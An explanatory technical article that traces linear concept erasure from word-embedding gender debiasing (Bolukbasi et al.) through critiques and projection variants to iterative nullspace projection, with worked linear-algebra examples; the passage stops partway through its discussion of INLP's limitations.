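# Linear concept erasure from word-embedding debiasing to LEACE

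## What linear concept erasure is and which fields wanted it

Linear concept erasure is a family of methods for editing the vectors inside a language model so that a linear classifier can no longer predict a chosen property from them. The property, or concept, can be anything for which there are labelled examples, such as the gender of the person a text describes or a word's part of speech. Researchers developed the four main methods between 2016 and 2023, at first to weaken gender stereotypes in word vectors and later also to find out which properties a model relies on. The mathematics is mostly linear algebra, and much of it can be shown in two dimensions.

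### From text to vector to classifier

A language model computes with lists of numbers, called vectors. The vector that encodes a word, a token (a word or a fragment of one) or a whole text is called a representation. The oldest kind of representation that matters here is the word embedding, a fixed table with one vector for each word. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) worked mainly with a word embedding made by word2vec, a program that derives vectors from which words appear near each other in text. This embedding was trained on Google News articles and had 300 numbers for each of about three million English words and phrases. The individual numbers have no assigned meaning, but words with similar meanings end up close together, and the differences between vectors reflect relations between words. For example, the difference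 between "man" and "woman" is roughly the same as the difference between "king" and "queen". The same arithmetic completes "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker".

Later models, such as Google's BERT, compute a new vector for every token at each layer of the network, based on the token's context. To represent a whole text, researchers often use the last-layer vector of a special marker token.

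To predict a property from such a vector, a linear classifier multiplies each entry by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant. With two classes, a positive total means one class and a negative total the other. With more classes, it computes one total per class. In matrix form, these totals are Wx + b, where x is the vector, each row of W holds the weights for one class and b holds the constants. Training finds weights that give the right answers on labelled examples.

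Suppose vectors had only two entries, so that every word is a point on a sheet of paper. The classifier's two weights form an arrow w from the origin, and a word's total depends only on how far the word lies along that arrow. If the constant is zero, the points with a total of zero form a line through the origin at right angles to the arrow. That line is both the decision boundary and the classifier's nullspace, the set of vectors that the weights map to zero.

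A projection is a linear map that flattens vectors onto a line, a plane or some larger subspace. To "project out" the direction w is to drop every point onto the nullspace:

Px = x − ((w·x) / (w·w)) w

With weights of 1 and 1, the point (3, 1) has a total of 4 and the point (−2, −1) has a total of −3, so the classifier tells them apart. Projection moves them to (1, −1) and (−0.5, 0.5), where both totals are zero. If the classifier also adds a constant, every projected point gets that constant as its score, and so the same label. This projection is orthogonal because it moves each point perpendicularly onto the line where the total is zero, which takes it to the nearest point on that line. An oblique projection moves points to the line at a different angle. The geometry is the same for vectors with 300 entries, where the nullspace of a single weight vector has 299 dimensions.

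This disables only one classifier. Another, with weights 1 and −1, gives the two flattened points totals of 2 and −1, so it can still separate them. Projecting out its direction as well would send both points to the origin. That would prevent any classifier from distinguishing them, but it would also remove all other information about the two words.

### The erasure problem

In *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022) framed the general task as a question. They asked whether, given a fixed set of vectors with concept labels, there is a function r such that the edited vectors r(x) do not predict the labels but keep as much as possible of the information in x. Without the second requirement the task is trivial, because, as Saillenfest (2026) points out in *MUtE*, a function that sends every input to the same constant vector erases any concept perfectly.

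*LEACE* (2023), by Belrose and colleagues, measures the damage from an edit as the average squared distance between the original and edited vectors. It minimizes this distance while ensuring that no linear predictor does better than a constant guess, a condition known as linear guardedness. If 70% of the people in a dataset are men, always guessing "man" is right 70% of the time, so successful erasure should bring a gender classifier's accuracy down to about 70%, not to 50% or zero.

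Users of the vectors want to avoid collateral damage, the loss of useful information other than the concept. Squared distance is only a proxy for this damage, because a small change to a vector can still destroy information that a particular task needs.

Concept erasure often targets only linear classifiers, partly because full erasure is so hard. It would require the edited vectors to be statistically independent of the concept, and Saillenfest still describes general nonlinear erasure as an open challenge. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) presents the linear version as a more tractable substitute. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) gave a positive reason for targeting linear classifiers, which is that the last layer of a neural classifier is itself linear. If no linear classifier can find gender in the vectors that enter this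 layer, the layer cannot base its decision on gender. They acknowledged that a nonlinear classifier may still find it.

All of these methods edit vectors after training. The model that produced the vectors is unchanged, and the eraser is an extra function placed on top of it or between its layers. Adversarial training, the older alternative, changes the model itself. An encoder learns its main task while a second network is trained to extract the protected information from the encoder's output, and the encoder is penalised whenever the second network succeeds. Ravfogel and colleagues objected in 2020 that such systems are notoriously hard to train. They also cited Elazar and Goldberg's 2018 finding that even when the attribute seemed to be gone, a different classifier of the same architecture could often still extract it. Adversarial training also needs a main task, which a ready-made table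 of word embeddings doesn't have.

Editing after training takes less compute than modifying training, and it works on a model that somebody else trained. But *LEACE* says that methods that modify training may be more promising if erasure at every layer works poorly in practice.

"Concept erasure" now also refers to a different task, removing knowledge about a subject such as Harry Potter from a model's weights, as in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (Suslik, Shafran and Geva, 2026).

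### Three research communities

Fairness researchers were the first to want concept erasure. They study how to keep automated decisions from depending on a protected attribute, such as gender or race, that should not affect the outcome. Bolukbasi and colleagues feared that word embeddings would amplify the stereotypes they contain, and gave the example of a hypothetical search engine. Somebody uses it to look for a computer science doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, whose directory lists 127 nearly identical student pages. An embedding can help because it relates "PhD student" to "graduate research assistant", but it also places computing terms closer to male names than to female names. If two pages differed only in the names John and Mary, the search engine would therefore rank John's higher.

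Existing methods for fair classification assumed that there were people to classify and a decision to make. Word embeddings involve neither, so these methods were of little use to researchers trying to debias them. The researchers instead proposed repairing the vectors themselves, before anyone knew what they would be used for. Ravfogel and colleagues applied this idea to classifiers in 2020, with hiring and loan approval in mind. They also warned that a classifier without access to gender may still treat men and women unequally by other standards, for instance by making more errors about one group than the other.

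Researchers began probing for a different reason, to find out what the vectors contained. To probe a model, a researcher runs it on labelled text, collects the representations and trains a small classifier to predict a property from them, such as each word's part of speech. High accuracy suggests that the representations encode the property. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) traces the practice to two 2015 studies, by Köhn and by Gupta and colleagues, which predicted grammatical and semantic properties from word embeddings.

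Linear classifiers, which linear concept erasure aims to defeat, were already standard in probing research. One reason is that a more powerful probe may memorise its training examples, in which case its accuracy reveals little about the model. Hewitt and Liang tested for this in 2019 by training probes on randomised labels, which a probe can learn only by memorising, and comparing their accuracy with that on the real labels. The gap tended to be large for linear probes and small for nonlinear ones.

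A deeper problem with probing is that a model may encode a property without using it. Belinkov cites an experiment by Ravichander and colleagues, who built training data in which a property had the same value in every example, so that a model gained nothing by tracking it. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the model's representations. With erasure, researchers can test whether a model uses a property by removing it from the representations, running the rest of the model on the edited vectors, and checking whether its behaviour changes. *LIBERTy* (2026), a benchmark for explanations of language models, measures a concept's effect as the difference between a model's predictions before and after LEACE has removed the concept.

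If erasing a concept also removes other information, the consequences differ for the two uses. A fairness researcher gets a less accurate classifier, and a small loss of accuracy may be acceptable. For a prober, it can ruin the experiment, because a drop in performance might come from losing the other information and so no longer shows that the model used the concept.

Mechanistic interpretability, the third community, aims to reverse-engineer the computations of neural networks into parts that people can understand. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) traces the name to Chris Olah, and its first public use to a series of posts that OpenAI researchers began in 2020. Olah wanted to distinguish the analysis of circuits, small groups of components that together perform a function, from what was then the dominant practice of highlighting the pixels that mattered to an image classifier.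 In a standard example, a language model continues "ABABA" with "B" because some components find an earlier "A" and others attend to what followed it.

Erasure is one possible intervention for this programme. If a circuit is thought to use a concept, deleting the concept at that point should change the output as the explanation predicts. *LEACE* in turn cites work from this community for the view that networks encode features in linear subspaces, which makes it more plausible that a linear eraser could be enough even in a deep network.

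Probing and mechanistic interpretability both study the internals of language models, but they began as separate fields. Many people now call any such study "mechanistic", which would include the 2020 method of nullspace projection, but that method predates the reverse-engineering programme's work on language. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, the series that introduced the term "mechanistic interpretability" moved from images to language only in 2021, whereas researchers in natural language processing had been publishing analyses of linguistic structure in neural models since at least 2016 and had held a dedicated workshop since 2018. The two groups missed much of each other's work. The mechanistic researchers published mostly on blogs and forums until mid-2023, and many entered the field because they thought that language models might endanger humanity.

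Some researchers from the older community complained that the newcomers were rediscovering known methods. One of them, Shauli Ravfogel, the first author of two of the four erasure methods, publicly described one piece of work from the mechanistic community in 2023 as already "published in the past". Saphra and Wiegreffe have also contributed to the older literature, so their account is not quite an outsider's. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) records the mechanistic community's reply that detailed mechanistic explanations give deeper insight into what a model does. That may well be right about explanation, but it has no bearing on who developed linear erasure. Working out how much the methods owe to each community means tracing borrowed ideas as well as dates, and it requires separate names for the two communities.

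### The four methods in order

- 2016: Bolukbasi and colleagues remove a gender direction from word embeddings, while trying to keep legitimate differences such as that between "king" and "queen".
- 2020: Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), from Ravfogel and colleagues, learns from labelled data which directions to remove.
- 2022: Relaxed Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure (R-LACE), from Ravfogel and colleagues, treats erasure as a game between a projection and a classifier.
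- 2023: Least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), from *LEACE*, gives an exact formula for the smallest edit that defeats every linear classifier.

Bolukbasi and colleagues, who developed the first method covered here, acknowledge that Schmidt had independently proposed a simpler scheme that aimed to remove gender from the embedding altogether. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) still uses LEACE, the last method covered, as its main method for erasing a concept across a whole dataset.

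## Removing a gender direction from word embeddings

Before changing any vectors, Bolukbasi and colleagues measured how closely the Google News embedding matched common gender stereotypes. They took its 50,000 most frequent entries, kept the 26,377 that were short and entirely lower-case, and rescaled every vector to length 1. The inner product w·v of two such vectors equals the cosine of the angle between them, so it can measure their similarity, with a value of 1 for identical vectors and 0 for perpendicular ones.

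### Occupations and analogies

The difference between the vectors for "she" and "he" gives an axis on which every word has a position. Among occupations, homemaker, nurse and receptionist lay furthest towards "she", and maestro, skipper and protege furthest towards "he". These positions correlated moderately (rank correlation 0.51) with ratings by ten crowd workers in the United States of how stereotypically male or female each occupation was. They correlated more strongly (0.81) with positions in a second embedding, trained with GloVe on web pages, so the pattern was not peculiar to the Google News text behind the first embedding.

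The other test used analogies. The usual puzzle supplies three words and asks for the fourth, but Bolukbasi and colleagues fixed only the pair she–he and scored every pair of words x and y against it:

S(x, y) = cos(she − he, x − y) if ‖x − y‖ ≤ 1, and 0 otherwise

A high score means the step from y to x points in nearly the same direction as the step from "he" to "she". The distance limit keeps the two words related in meaning. Without it, "her" would be the best partner for the vast majority of words. Ten workers judged each of the 150 highest-scoring pairs. They found 72 appropriate, such as queen–king, and 29 stereotypical, such as nurse–surgeon and sewing–carpentry.

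The analogies that made the problem famous are weak evidence of bias. *Fair is Better than Sensational* (Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot, 2019) points out that the standard analogy solver is coded never to return one of the three input words, so it cannot answer that man is to doctor as woman is to doctor. When Nissim and colleagues removed this restriction, the solver gave that answer, and it completed "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "computer programmer". The pair-scoring formula depends less on the person choosing the query, but its results change with its settings. For "doctor", it gave "midwife" with the original settings, "nurse" with a distance limit of 0.9 and "gynecologist" with a vocabulary of 100,000 words. Bolukbasi and colleagues had disclosed the restriction in an appendix, and Nissim and colleagues don't doubt that embeddings contain human biases. The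 occupation ratings are better evidence of those biases because they don't involve analogies.

### Finding the direction

A single pair of words is an unreliable basis for a gender direction because words can have several meanings. "Man", for example, can also mean humanity, or be a verb, as in "man the station". Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore combined ten pairs: she–he, her–his, woman–man, Mary–John, herself–himself, daughter–son, mother–father, gal–guy, girl–boy and female–male. To test the pairs, they asked crowd workers for one list of words that are male or female by definition and another of words that are male or female by stereotype. They then guessed each word's gender by which member of a pair it was closer to, and were right 75% to 93% of the time, depending on the pair and the list.

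The ten difference vectors d₁, …, d₁₀ are not parallel, so the method needs a compromise between them. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Here its first component is the unit vector g that maximises

(g·d₁)² + (g·d₂)² + … + (g·d₁₀)²

The first component accounted for far more of the variation than any other, and Bolukbasi and colleagues took it as the gender direction. Their algorithm also accepts a subspace of several directions, but they used one. Ten years later, *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?* (Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi, 2026) reported that the first component accounted for only about 48% of the variation and that it took ten components to pass 93%.

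With g in hand, the average overlap of supposedly neutral words with the gender direction can serve as a measure of direct bias:

DirectBias = average over neutral words w of |cos(w, g)|^c

The exponent c sets how strict the measure is. With c = 1, it is the plain average, and as c approaches 0, even a slight overlap counts in full. For 327 occupation words and c = 1, the result was 0.08.

Neutral words can also resemble each other because of gender, which Bolukbasi and colleagues called indirect bias. "Receptionist", for example, is much closer to "softball" than to "football", probably because both "receptionist" and "softball" have female associations. To estimate gender's share in such a similarity, they split each vector into its part along g and the remainder w⊥, and compared the similarity before and after removing the first part:

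β(w, v) = [w·v − (w⊥·v⊥)/(‖w⊥‖‖v⊥‖)] / (w·v)

For "receptionist" and "softball" β was 67%. For "pitcher" and "softball" it was about −1%, as one would hope, since pitchers do play softball.

### Hard debiasing

The main algorithm, hard debiasing, treats gender-neutral words differently from words like "mother" and "king", whose definitions include a gender. Bolukbasi and colleagues drew up a list of 218 gender-specific words from dictionary definitions, then trained a linear classifier to extend the list to the full vocabulary of three million words. The extended list had 6,449 words, and they treated every other word as neutral.

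The step called "neutralise" projects each neutral word off the gender direction and rescales the result to length 1:

w ← (w − (w·g)g) / ‖w − (w·g)g‖

This is the orthogonal projection described earlier, with g in the place of a trained classifier's weights.

Neutralising isn't enough to make a word equally similar to both members of a pair, because "grandmother" and "grandfather" also differ in ways that g does not capture. In the original embedding "babysit" is much closer to "grandmother". The next step, "equalise", therefore gives both members the same vector apart from gender. It averages the pair, removes the average's component along g to get a vector ν, and then places the two words symmetrically on either side:

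e ← ν ± √(1 − ‖ν‖²) g

A three-dimensional example shows why both steps matter. Let the gender direction g be (1, 0, 0) and let "nurse" be (0.6, 0.8, 0). Neutralising moves "nurse" to (0, 0.8, 0), and rescaling moves it to (0, 1, 0). Suppose the female word of a pair is (0.8, 0.6, 0) and the male word is (0.28, 0, 0.96). Their similarities to the neutralised "nurse" are 0.6 and 0, so the female word is still much closer to it. Equalising computes ν = (0, 0.3, 0.48) and moves the female word to about (0.82, 0.3, 0.48) and the male word to about (−0.82, 0.3, 0.48). Both now have a similarity of 0.3 to "nurse". The two words remain distinct, so analogies such as "father is to mother as male is to female" can still hold.

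Equalising removes some useful distinctions between words. For example, English speakers "grandfather" a regulation but never "grandmother" one, and a language model that treats the two words alike apart from gender cannot capture this difference.

### The soft variant

Soft debiasing trades some bias reduction for a smaller disturbance. Instead of handling neutral and gendered words separately, it applies one linear map T to the whole vocabulary. Let the columns of W be all the word vectors, let those of N be the neutral ones, and let B be the gender direction. T is the matrix that minimises

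‖(TW)ᵀ(TW) − WᵀW‖² + λ‖(TN)ᵀ(TB)‖²

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The first term penalises changes in the similarities between words, and the second penalises whatever overlap remains between neutral words and gender. A very large λ removes that overlap completely, as neutralising does. Bolukbasi and colleagues used 0.2. A later tool, which *Visualization for interactively adjusting the de-bias effect of word embedding* (2025) describes, offers a more direct control by letting the user choose what fraction of a word's gender component to subtract.

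### Results on analogies and benchmarks

After hard debiasing, Bolukbasi and colleagues generated 150 new she–he analogies and had workers judge them. The share that most workers found stereotypical fell from 19% to 6%, while the number of appropriate analogies stayed about the same. The completion of "he is to doctor as she is to" changed from "nurse" to "physician". Soft debiasing removed less of the bias.

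Neither variant did much harm on standard benchmarks, two of which compare word similarities with human ratings, while the other consists of analogy puzzles.

| Benchmark | Original | Hard-debiased | Soft-debiased |
|---|---|---|---|
| RG similarity | 62.3 | 62.4 | 62.4 |
| WS similarity | 54.5 | 54.1 | 54.2 |
| MSR analogies | 57.0 | 57.0 | 56.8 |

Much of the fall from 19% to 6% follows from the arithmetic, so it is less impressive than it looks. After equalising, the vector she − he lies exactly along g, and the difference between any two neutralised words is perpendicular to g, so every such pair scores zero. "Nurse" and "surgeon" could not have reappeared on the list as a pair, whatever else the embedding still contained. Each of the nine pairs that a majority still judged stereotypical, including hostess–bartender and ballerina–dancer, has a word from the gender-specific list.

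The evidence on indirect bias was weaker. Bolukbasi and colleagues had no independent standard for how much of the similarity between two words gender should explain, so they relied on a single example, returning to "softball". After debiasing, "infielder" and "major leaguer" ranked near the top, and "receptionist" and "waitress" had moved down, though "bookkeeper" was still fourth. They called this a promising qualitative improvement, but the method later turned out to fail on indirect bias.

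### Lipstick on a pig

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, accepted that hard debiasing perfectly removes the gender direction from neutral words, but doubted that this removes gender bias. To test this, they took the most strongly biased words in the original embedding, excluding inherently gendered ones such as "queen", and checked whether the debiased vectors could still be used to tell whether each word had originally been male-biased or female-biased.

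One experiment used k-means, an algorithm that groups points around a chosen number of centres without using labels, on the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words. With two centres, the clusters matched the words' original bias with 99.9% accuracy before debiasing and 92.5% after it. A second experiment used the 5,000 most biased words. A nonlinear classifier trained on 1,000 of them predicted the original bias of the other 4,000 with 98.25% accuracy from the original vectors and 88.88% from the debiased ones. Guessing would have given 50% in both experiments.

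The classifier was nonlinear, but a linear one can also get at least 92.5% of these 1,000 words right. This follows from the clustering result, because the boundary between two k-means clusters is a flat surface halfway between the centres, which a linear classifier can reproduce exactly. The embedding therefore falls far short of linear guardedness.

After debiasing, "nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Gonen and Goldberg measured the share of each word's nearest neighbours that were originally male-biased or female-biased, and correlated it with the word's own original bias. Debiasing reduced the correlation only from 0.741 to 0.686 across the vocabulary, and from 0.747 to 0.606 for professions. They also ran the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which compares the average similarity of two sets of words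 to two other sets. Male and female first names still differed in their association with career and family words, and with mathematics and arts words. For science and arts words, the difference was barely significant (p = 0.047).

Training a new embedding did not help either. GN-GloVe, from Zhao and colleagues, trains word vectors so that most gender information ends up in the last entry of each vector, which users can then drop. Clustering on these vectors was still 85.6% accurate, and the classifier was 96.53% accurate.

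These tests may confuse gender with topic. Gonen and Goldberg's list of words at the female extreme includes "breastfeeding", "bra" and "diets", and their list at the male extreme includes "teammates" and "knee surgery". A clustering algorithm might separate these words even if they had no gender associations. Bolukbasi and colleagues explicitly wanted to keep fashion words together and football words together, but they also wanted to reduce gender associations among neutral words. These aims conflict wherever topics have a gender skew. For the use that worried Gonen and Goldberg, it makes no difference whether the similarity comes from gender or topic. A résumé classifier that learns from biased hiring records to prefer some stereotypically male words can extend that preference to similar words, even if it never encounters "he" or "she".

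### Why one direction was not enough

The inner product of two word vectors is the product of their components along the gender direction g plus the inner product of their remaining components. If "nurse" and "receptionist" each have a component of 0.3 along g, removing it lowers their inner product by only 0.09. Most of their similarity comes from the other 299 dimensions, which the projection doesn't change, so words that had the same bias before the projection remain close together afterwards.

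The gender direction g is computed by PCA on she–he and similar pairs, so it captures what distinguishes explicitly gendered words from each other. The calculation doesn't involve words like "nurse" or "surgeon". Suppose that female-biased words average 0.2 along g and 0.5 along a perpendicular direction related to caring work, while male-biased words average −0.2 and −0.5. Projecting out g removes the gap of 0.4 along g but leaves the larger gap of 1.0 along the other direction. Gonen and Goldberg write that the gender direction is a way to measure a word's gender association but "does not determine it".

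Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, proved what projection guarantees for embeddings such as word2vec's and GloVe's, which in effect compress a large table of how often words occur together. If the compression loses nothing and some further conditions hold, projection is equivalent to training on text in which a neutral word is associated equally with both members of each chosen pair. The projection must remove every direction that the pairs' differences span, so removing a single principal component is not enough. The guarantee also covers only the chosen pairs. Removing man − woman, for example, does not guarantee that a neutral word will be associated equally with policeman and policewoman. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggested that this might be why clustering still worked.

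In *Exploring the Linear Subspace Hypothesis in Gender Bias Mitigation*, Vargas and Cotterell (2020) built a nonlinear version of the method to test whether gender bias lies in a linear subspace. They concluded that a linear subspace does capture it well. The method's shortcomings are therefore more likely to come from the choice of directions than from the use of linear ones.

Removing more components from the same PCA does not clearly solve the problem. Kresin and colleagues tried it on word2vec, GloVe and FastText. Removing the first component reduced direct bias almost to zero in all three. As they removed more components, WEAT scores rose and fell irregularly, while the vectors moved steadily further from their original positions and words tended to lose more of their old neighbours. Ethayarajh and colleagues proved that WEAT can show bias merely because one comparison word is more frequent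 than another, so these scores are imperfect evidence. Still, the pattern fits the clustering results, because the later components come from the same handful of gendered pairs and so have no special connection to the stereotypes among neutral words.

### Projecting every word

Dev and Phillips (2019), in *Attenuating Bias in Word Vectors*, still used a single direction v, but projected it out of every word vector, including those for gendered words such as "he" and "she". This requires no list of gender-specific words and no equalising, and its aim is similar to that of Ben Schmidt's earlier proposal. Dev and Phillips also introduced a new way to derive v, by subtracting the average vector of ten common male first names from that of ten female ones. This direction had a cosine of 0.809 with the one derived from word pairs. Deriving v from names doesn't require natural opposites, so the same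 method works for ethnicity and age.

They reported that plain projection debiases better than hard debiasing, but their results, on a GloVe embedding of Wikipedia, are mixed. One test ranks professions by similarity to the average male word and again by similarity to the average female word, then correlates the two rankings. The correlation was 0.798 before debiasing, 0.917 after hard debiasing and 0.996 after projection. But the word pairs in this test were the ones that defined v. When the test used first names instead, hard debiasing scored 0.968 and the same projection only 0.935. The two methods scored about the same on WEAT. Projection preserved word similarities clearly better, with agreement with human ratings falling from 0.637 to 0.627, compared with a fall to 0.537 after hard debiasing. None of these tests measures whether formerly biased words still cluster.

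Prost, Thain and Bolukbasi (2019), in *Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification*, tested how editing word vectors affects a classifier that uses them. They trained a neural network to recognise 28 occupations from online biographies and measured the true positive rate (TPR) gap, which is the difference between women and men in how often the network recognises true members of an occupation, averaged over occupations.

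| Vectors | Accuracy | TPR gap |
|---|---|---|
| Original GloVe | 0.818 | 0.091 |
| Hard-debiased | 0.807 | 0.119 |
| All words projected, no equalising | 0.815 | 0.103 |
| Pairs equalised, no projection | 0.817 | 0.080 |
| All words projected and pairs equalised | 0.817 | 0.069 |

Hard debiasing made the classifier less fair. Prost and colleagues suggest that this is because about 95% of the words in a biography are neutral, and their small, random gender components normally mask the signal from "he" and "she". Neutralising removes this noise and leaves the signal. Projecting every word without equalising, as Dev and Phillips recommend, also widened the gap. The gap shrank below its original size only when the procedure also merged each listed pair, such as "he" and "she", into a single vector. These results come from one dataset and one type of network, and projection looked better on another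 task. *On Measuring and Mitigating Biased Inferences of Word Embeddings* (2019) reports that removing the he–she direction substantially reduced gendered conclusions in a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, whereas removing random directions had little effect. Test accuracy rose slightly, from 86.98% to 87.20%.

Projecting the gender direction out of every word also removes gender from words where it belongs. *OSCaR* (2020) gives the example of "pregnant", which loses part of its connection to "mother", and proposes rotating the gender and occupation directions until they are perpendicular instead of deleting either. *Double-Hard Debias* (2020) removes a further dominant direction before applying hard debiasing. It chooses the direction whose removal most reduces the clustering that Gonen and Goldberg had found. Ravfogel and colleagues blamed the shortcomings of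 earlier methods on choosing one or a few directions by intuition. In 2020 they used trained classifiers to choose the directions instead, and found dozens to hundreds that carried gender.

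## Iterative nullspace projection

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in 2020, uses labelled examples to find where in the vectors a concept lies, so nobody has to guess. A classifier learns to predict the labels, the method projects the vectors onto that classifier's nullspace, and a second classifier, trained on the projected vectors, finds information about the concept that the first one missed. Ravfogel and colleagues saw this as a combination of two older approaches. INLP edits finished vectors with a linear projection, as Bolukbasi and colleagues did, and learns from data what to remove, as adversarial training does.

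*What Happens to a Dataset Transformed by a Projection-based Concept Removal Method?* (2024) credits Xu and colleagues with introducing linear projection for concept removal in 2017, although Bolukbasi and colleagues had projected word vectors a year earlier. Xu and colleagues wanted to protect privacy, and their method is closely related to INLP. INLP starts from classifiers for the protected attribute, whereas their method starts from the classifier for the main task and removes information that this classifier does not use. Any gender information that the classifier uses therefore stays in place.

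### The algorithm

The user supplies a set of vectors and a concept label for each. The method then has four steps:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the concept from the vectors.
2. Project every vector onto the nullspace of that classifier.
3. Train a fresh classifier on the projected vectors, and project them onto its nullspace as well.
4. Repeat until a fresh classifier does no better than always guessing the most common label, or until a fixed number of rounds is over.

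If the concept has two values, the classifier has a single weight vector w, and the projection matrix is

P = I − wwᵀ / (wᵀw)

where I is the identity matrix. This is the projection formula from the two-dimensional example, written as a matrix. With k classes and a weight matrix W, none of whose rows is a combination of the others, the projection is

P = I − Wᵀ(WWᵀ)⁻¹W

and a single round removes k dimensions instead of one. After n rounds, the eraser is the product Pₙ…P₂P₁, a single matrix that users can also apply to new vectors.

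Iterative nullspace projection can use any linear classifier. Ravfogel and colleagues mostly used support vector machines (SVMs), which place the boundary where it leaves the widest possible gap between the classes.

A dataset can pass the stopping test as a whole even if a classifier can still predict gender within part of it, such as among the nurses. So when the vectors were meant for a classification task, Ravfogel and colleagues trained each round's gender classifier on one randomly chosen class of that task, such as a single profession.

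### Why the projections combine neatly

Each new classifier's weight vector is perpendicular to all the earlier ones. Suppose the first round has projected out w₁ and training of the second classifier starts from w₂ = 0. The classifier's output depends on w₂ only through w₂·x, so each step of gradient descent adds a multiple of a training vector to w₂. After the first projection, all the training vectors are perpendicular to w₁, and so is any sum of their multiples, so w₁·w₂ = 0.

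The starting value of w₂ matters because any initial component along w₁ would have no effect on the output for projected vectors, so plain gradient descent would never remove it. A penalty on large weights, which the SVMs had, does remove it.

The product of two projections is not usually a projection. For example, projecting the point (1, 0) onto the diagonal through (1, 1) gives (0.5, 0.5), and projecting that onto the horizontal axis gives (0.5, 0). Going through both steps again gives (0.25, 0), whereas a projection would leave the point where it was. But if w₁ and w₂ are perpendicular and have length 1, then

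P₂P₁ = (I − w₂w₂ᵀ)(I − w₁w₁ᵀ) = I − w₁w₁ᵀ − w₂w₂ᵀ

because the remaining term contains w₂ᵀw₁, which is zero. The order of the two projections then makes no difference, so applying the product twice gives P₂P₁P₂P₁ = P₂P₂P₁P₁ = P₂P₁, the same as applying it once. The product is the orthogonal projection onto the vectors that both classifiers map to zero. The same argument covers any number of rounds, so a later round never restores what an earlier one removed.

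Multiplying dozens of matrices accumulates rounding errors. The published code instead adds the matrices that project onto each classifier's weights and projects onto the nullspace of the sum. This gives a valid projection even when the weight vectors are not exactly perpendicular.

Ravfogel and colleagues also proved a limit on the damage from one round. For a weight vector w of length 1 and any two vectors x and x′,

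| ‖x − x′‖ − ‖Px − Px′‖ | ≤ |w·x − w·x′|

Each round of projection preserves the distance between any two words with the same score on that round's gender classifier. However, the changes from many rounds can add up.

### From a direction to a set of labels

Ravfogel and colleagues ran their main test on word embeddings using GloVe vectors for the 150,000 most common words. They used the he–she direction to label 7,500 words as male-biased, 7,500 as female-biased and 7,500 as neutral.

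INLP uses the hand-picked direction, which the 2016 method removed, only to sort words into groups. The classifiers then learn any direction that helps tell the groups apart. If female-biased words also differ from male-biased ones along a direction related to caring work, a classifier can pick that up even if no one thought to look for it. Because the labels still come from the he–she axis, INLP removes whatever correlates with that axis, which may not match gender bias by some independent standard.

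After 35 rounds, the accuracy of a linear SVM at telling male-biased from female-biased words had fallen from 100% to 49.3%, where guessing would give 50%. (A small neural network still managed 85.0%.)

To check that this was not just the result of removing more directions, Ravfogel and colleagues compared ten rounds of INLP with removing the differences between the ten word pairs from 2016. Linear accuracy was 54.4% after INLP and 80.7% after removing the hand-picked directions. This comparison may favor INLP, because the classifiers in the main experiment distinguished three classes, so each round could remove up to three dimensions. If the comparison used the same classifiers, ten rounds could have removed as many as thirty. But the hand-picked directions also did poorly in 2022, when Ravfogel and colleagues removed up to ten principal components of the same pairs and accuracy hardly changed.

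INLP also did much better than hard debiasing on clustering. Before the projection, k-means with two centres perfectly separated the 2,000 most male-biased words from the 2,000 most female-biased words. Afterwards, the agreement between clusters and groups was 0.31%, where 100% is a perfect match. This more or less follows from the SVM result, since a linear classifier can reproduce any split that k-means makes with two centres.

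The nearest neighbours changed much less. Ravfogel and colleagues repeated Gonen and Goldberg's neighbour test, using the 100 nearest neighbours of each profession in a 2016 list. The correlation between a profession's original bias and its neighbours' bias fell only from 0.852 to 0.734. Hard debiasing had lowered the correlation slightly more in Gonen and Goldberg's test, though from a different starting point.

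The clustering and neighbour results are compatible, because linear erasure removes overall differences between the two groups but small pockets of related words can remain. "Chemist" stays close to other scientific words, which were originally male-biased, so it still counts as male-biased when measured by its neighbours. Like Gonen and Goldberg's clusters, this measure can't separate gender from topic. Ravfogel and colleagues pointed out that the result need not reflect a bias in "chemist" itself.

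### Why INLP removes too many dimensions

An orthogonal projection moves each vector to the nearest point in the classifier's nullspace, so it is hard to find a better way to disable that one classifier. But the classifier's direction is usually the wrong one to remove when the goal is to erase the concept.

Ravfogel and colleagues showed this in 2022 for linear regression, where the algebra is simple. Let X be a matrix with one representation per row and y the column of labels, with the averages subtracted from both. The weights that best predict y are

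θ = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy

and the covariance between the vectors and the labels points along

c = Xᵀy

With two groups, c is parallel to the difference between the group means. Projecting out c changes the covariance to Pc, which is zero. This is enough to prevent linear regression from doing better than predicting the average label every time.

INLP projects out θ instead. This leaves part of c behind unless the two directions are parallel, which happens only if c is an eigenvector of XᵀX, for example when the entries of the vectors are uncorrelated and have equal variance. In general, the entries are correlated or have unequal variances, so a good predictor puts less weight on directions in which the vectors vary a lot for unrelated reasons, and it uses some entries to cancel out noise in others. These adjustments improve the predictions but turn θ away from the difference between the means.

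*Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension* (Jin, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two independent, normally distributed numbers, S and N, each with mean zero and variance one. The concept is whether S is positive, and the representation is the vector (S + N, N). The best weights for a linear classifier are (1, −1), because subtracting the second entry from the first recovers S. However, the group means differ only in the first entry, since N averages zero in both groups. Setting the first entry to zero therefore erases the concept completely and keeps N.

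INLP with a least-squares classifier removes the direction (1, −1). This leaves the direction (1, 1), along which the weighted sum is S + 2N. The sign of this sum still agrees with the sign of S about 65% of the time, so INLP needs a second round. That round removes the only remaining dimension, which also erases N. If the same information were encoded as the vector (S, N), one round would be enough.

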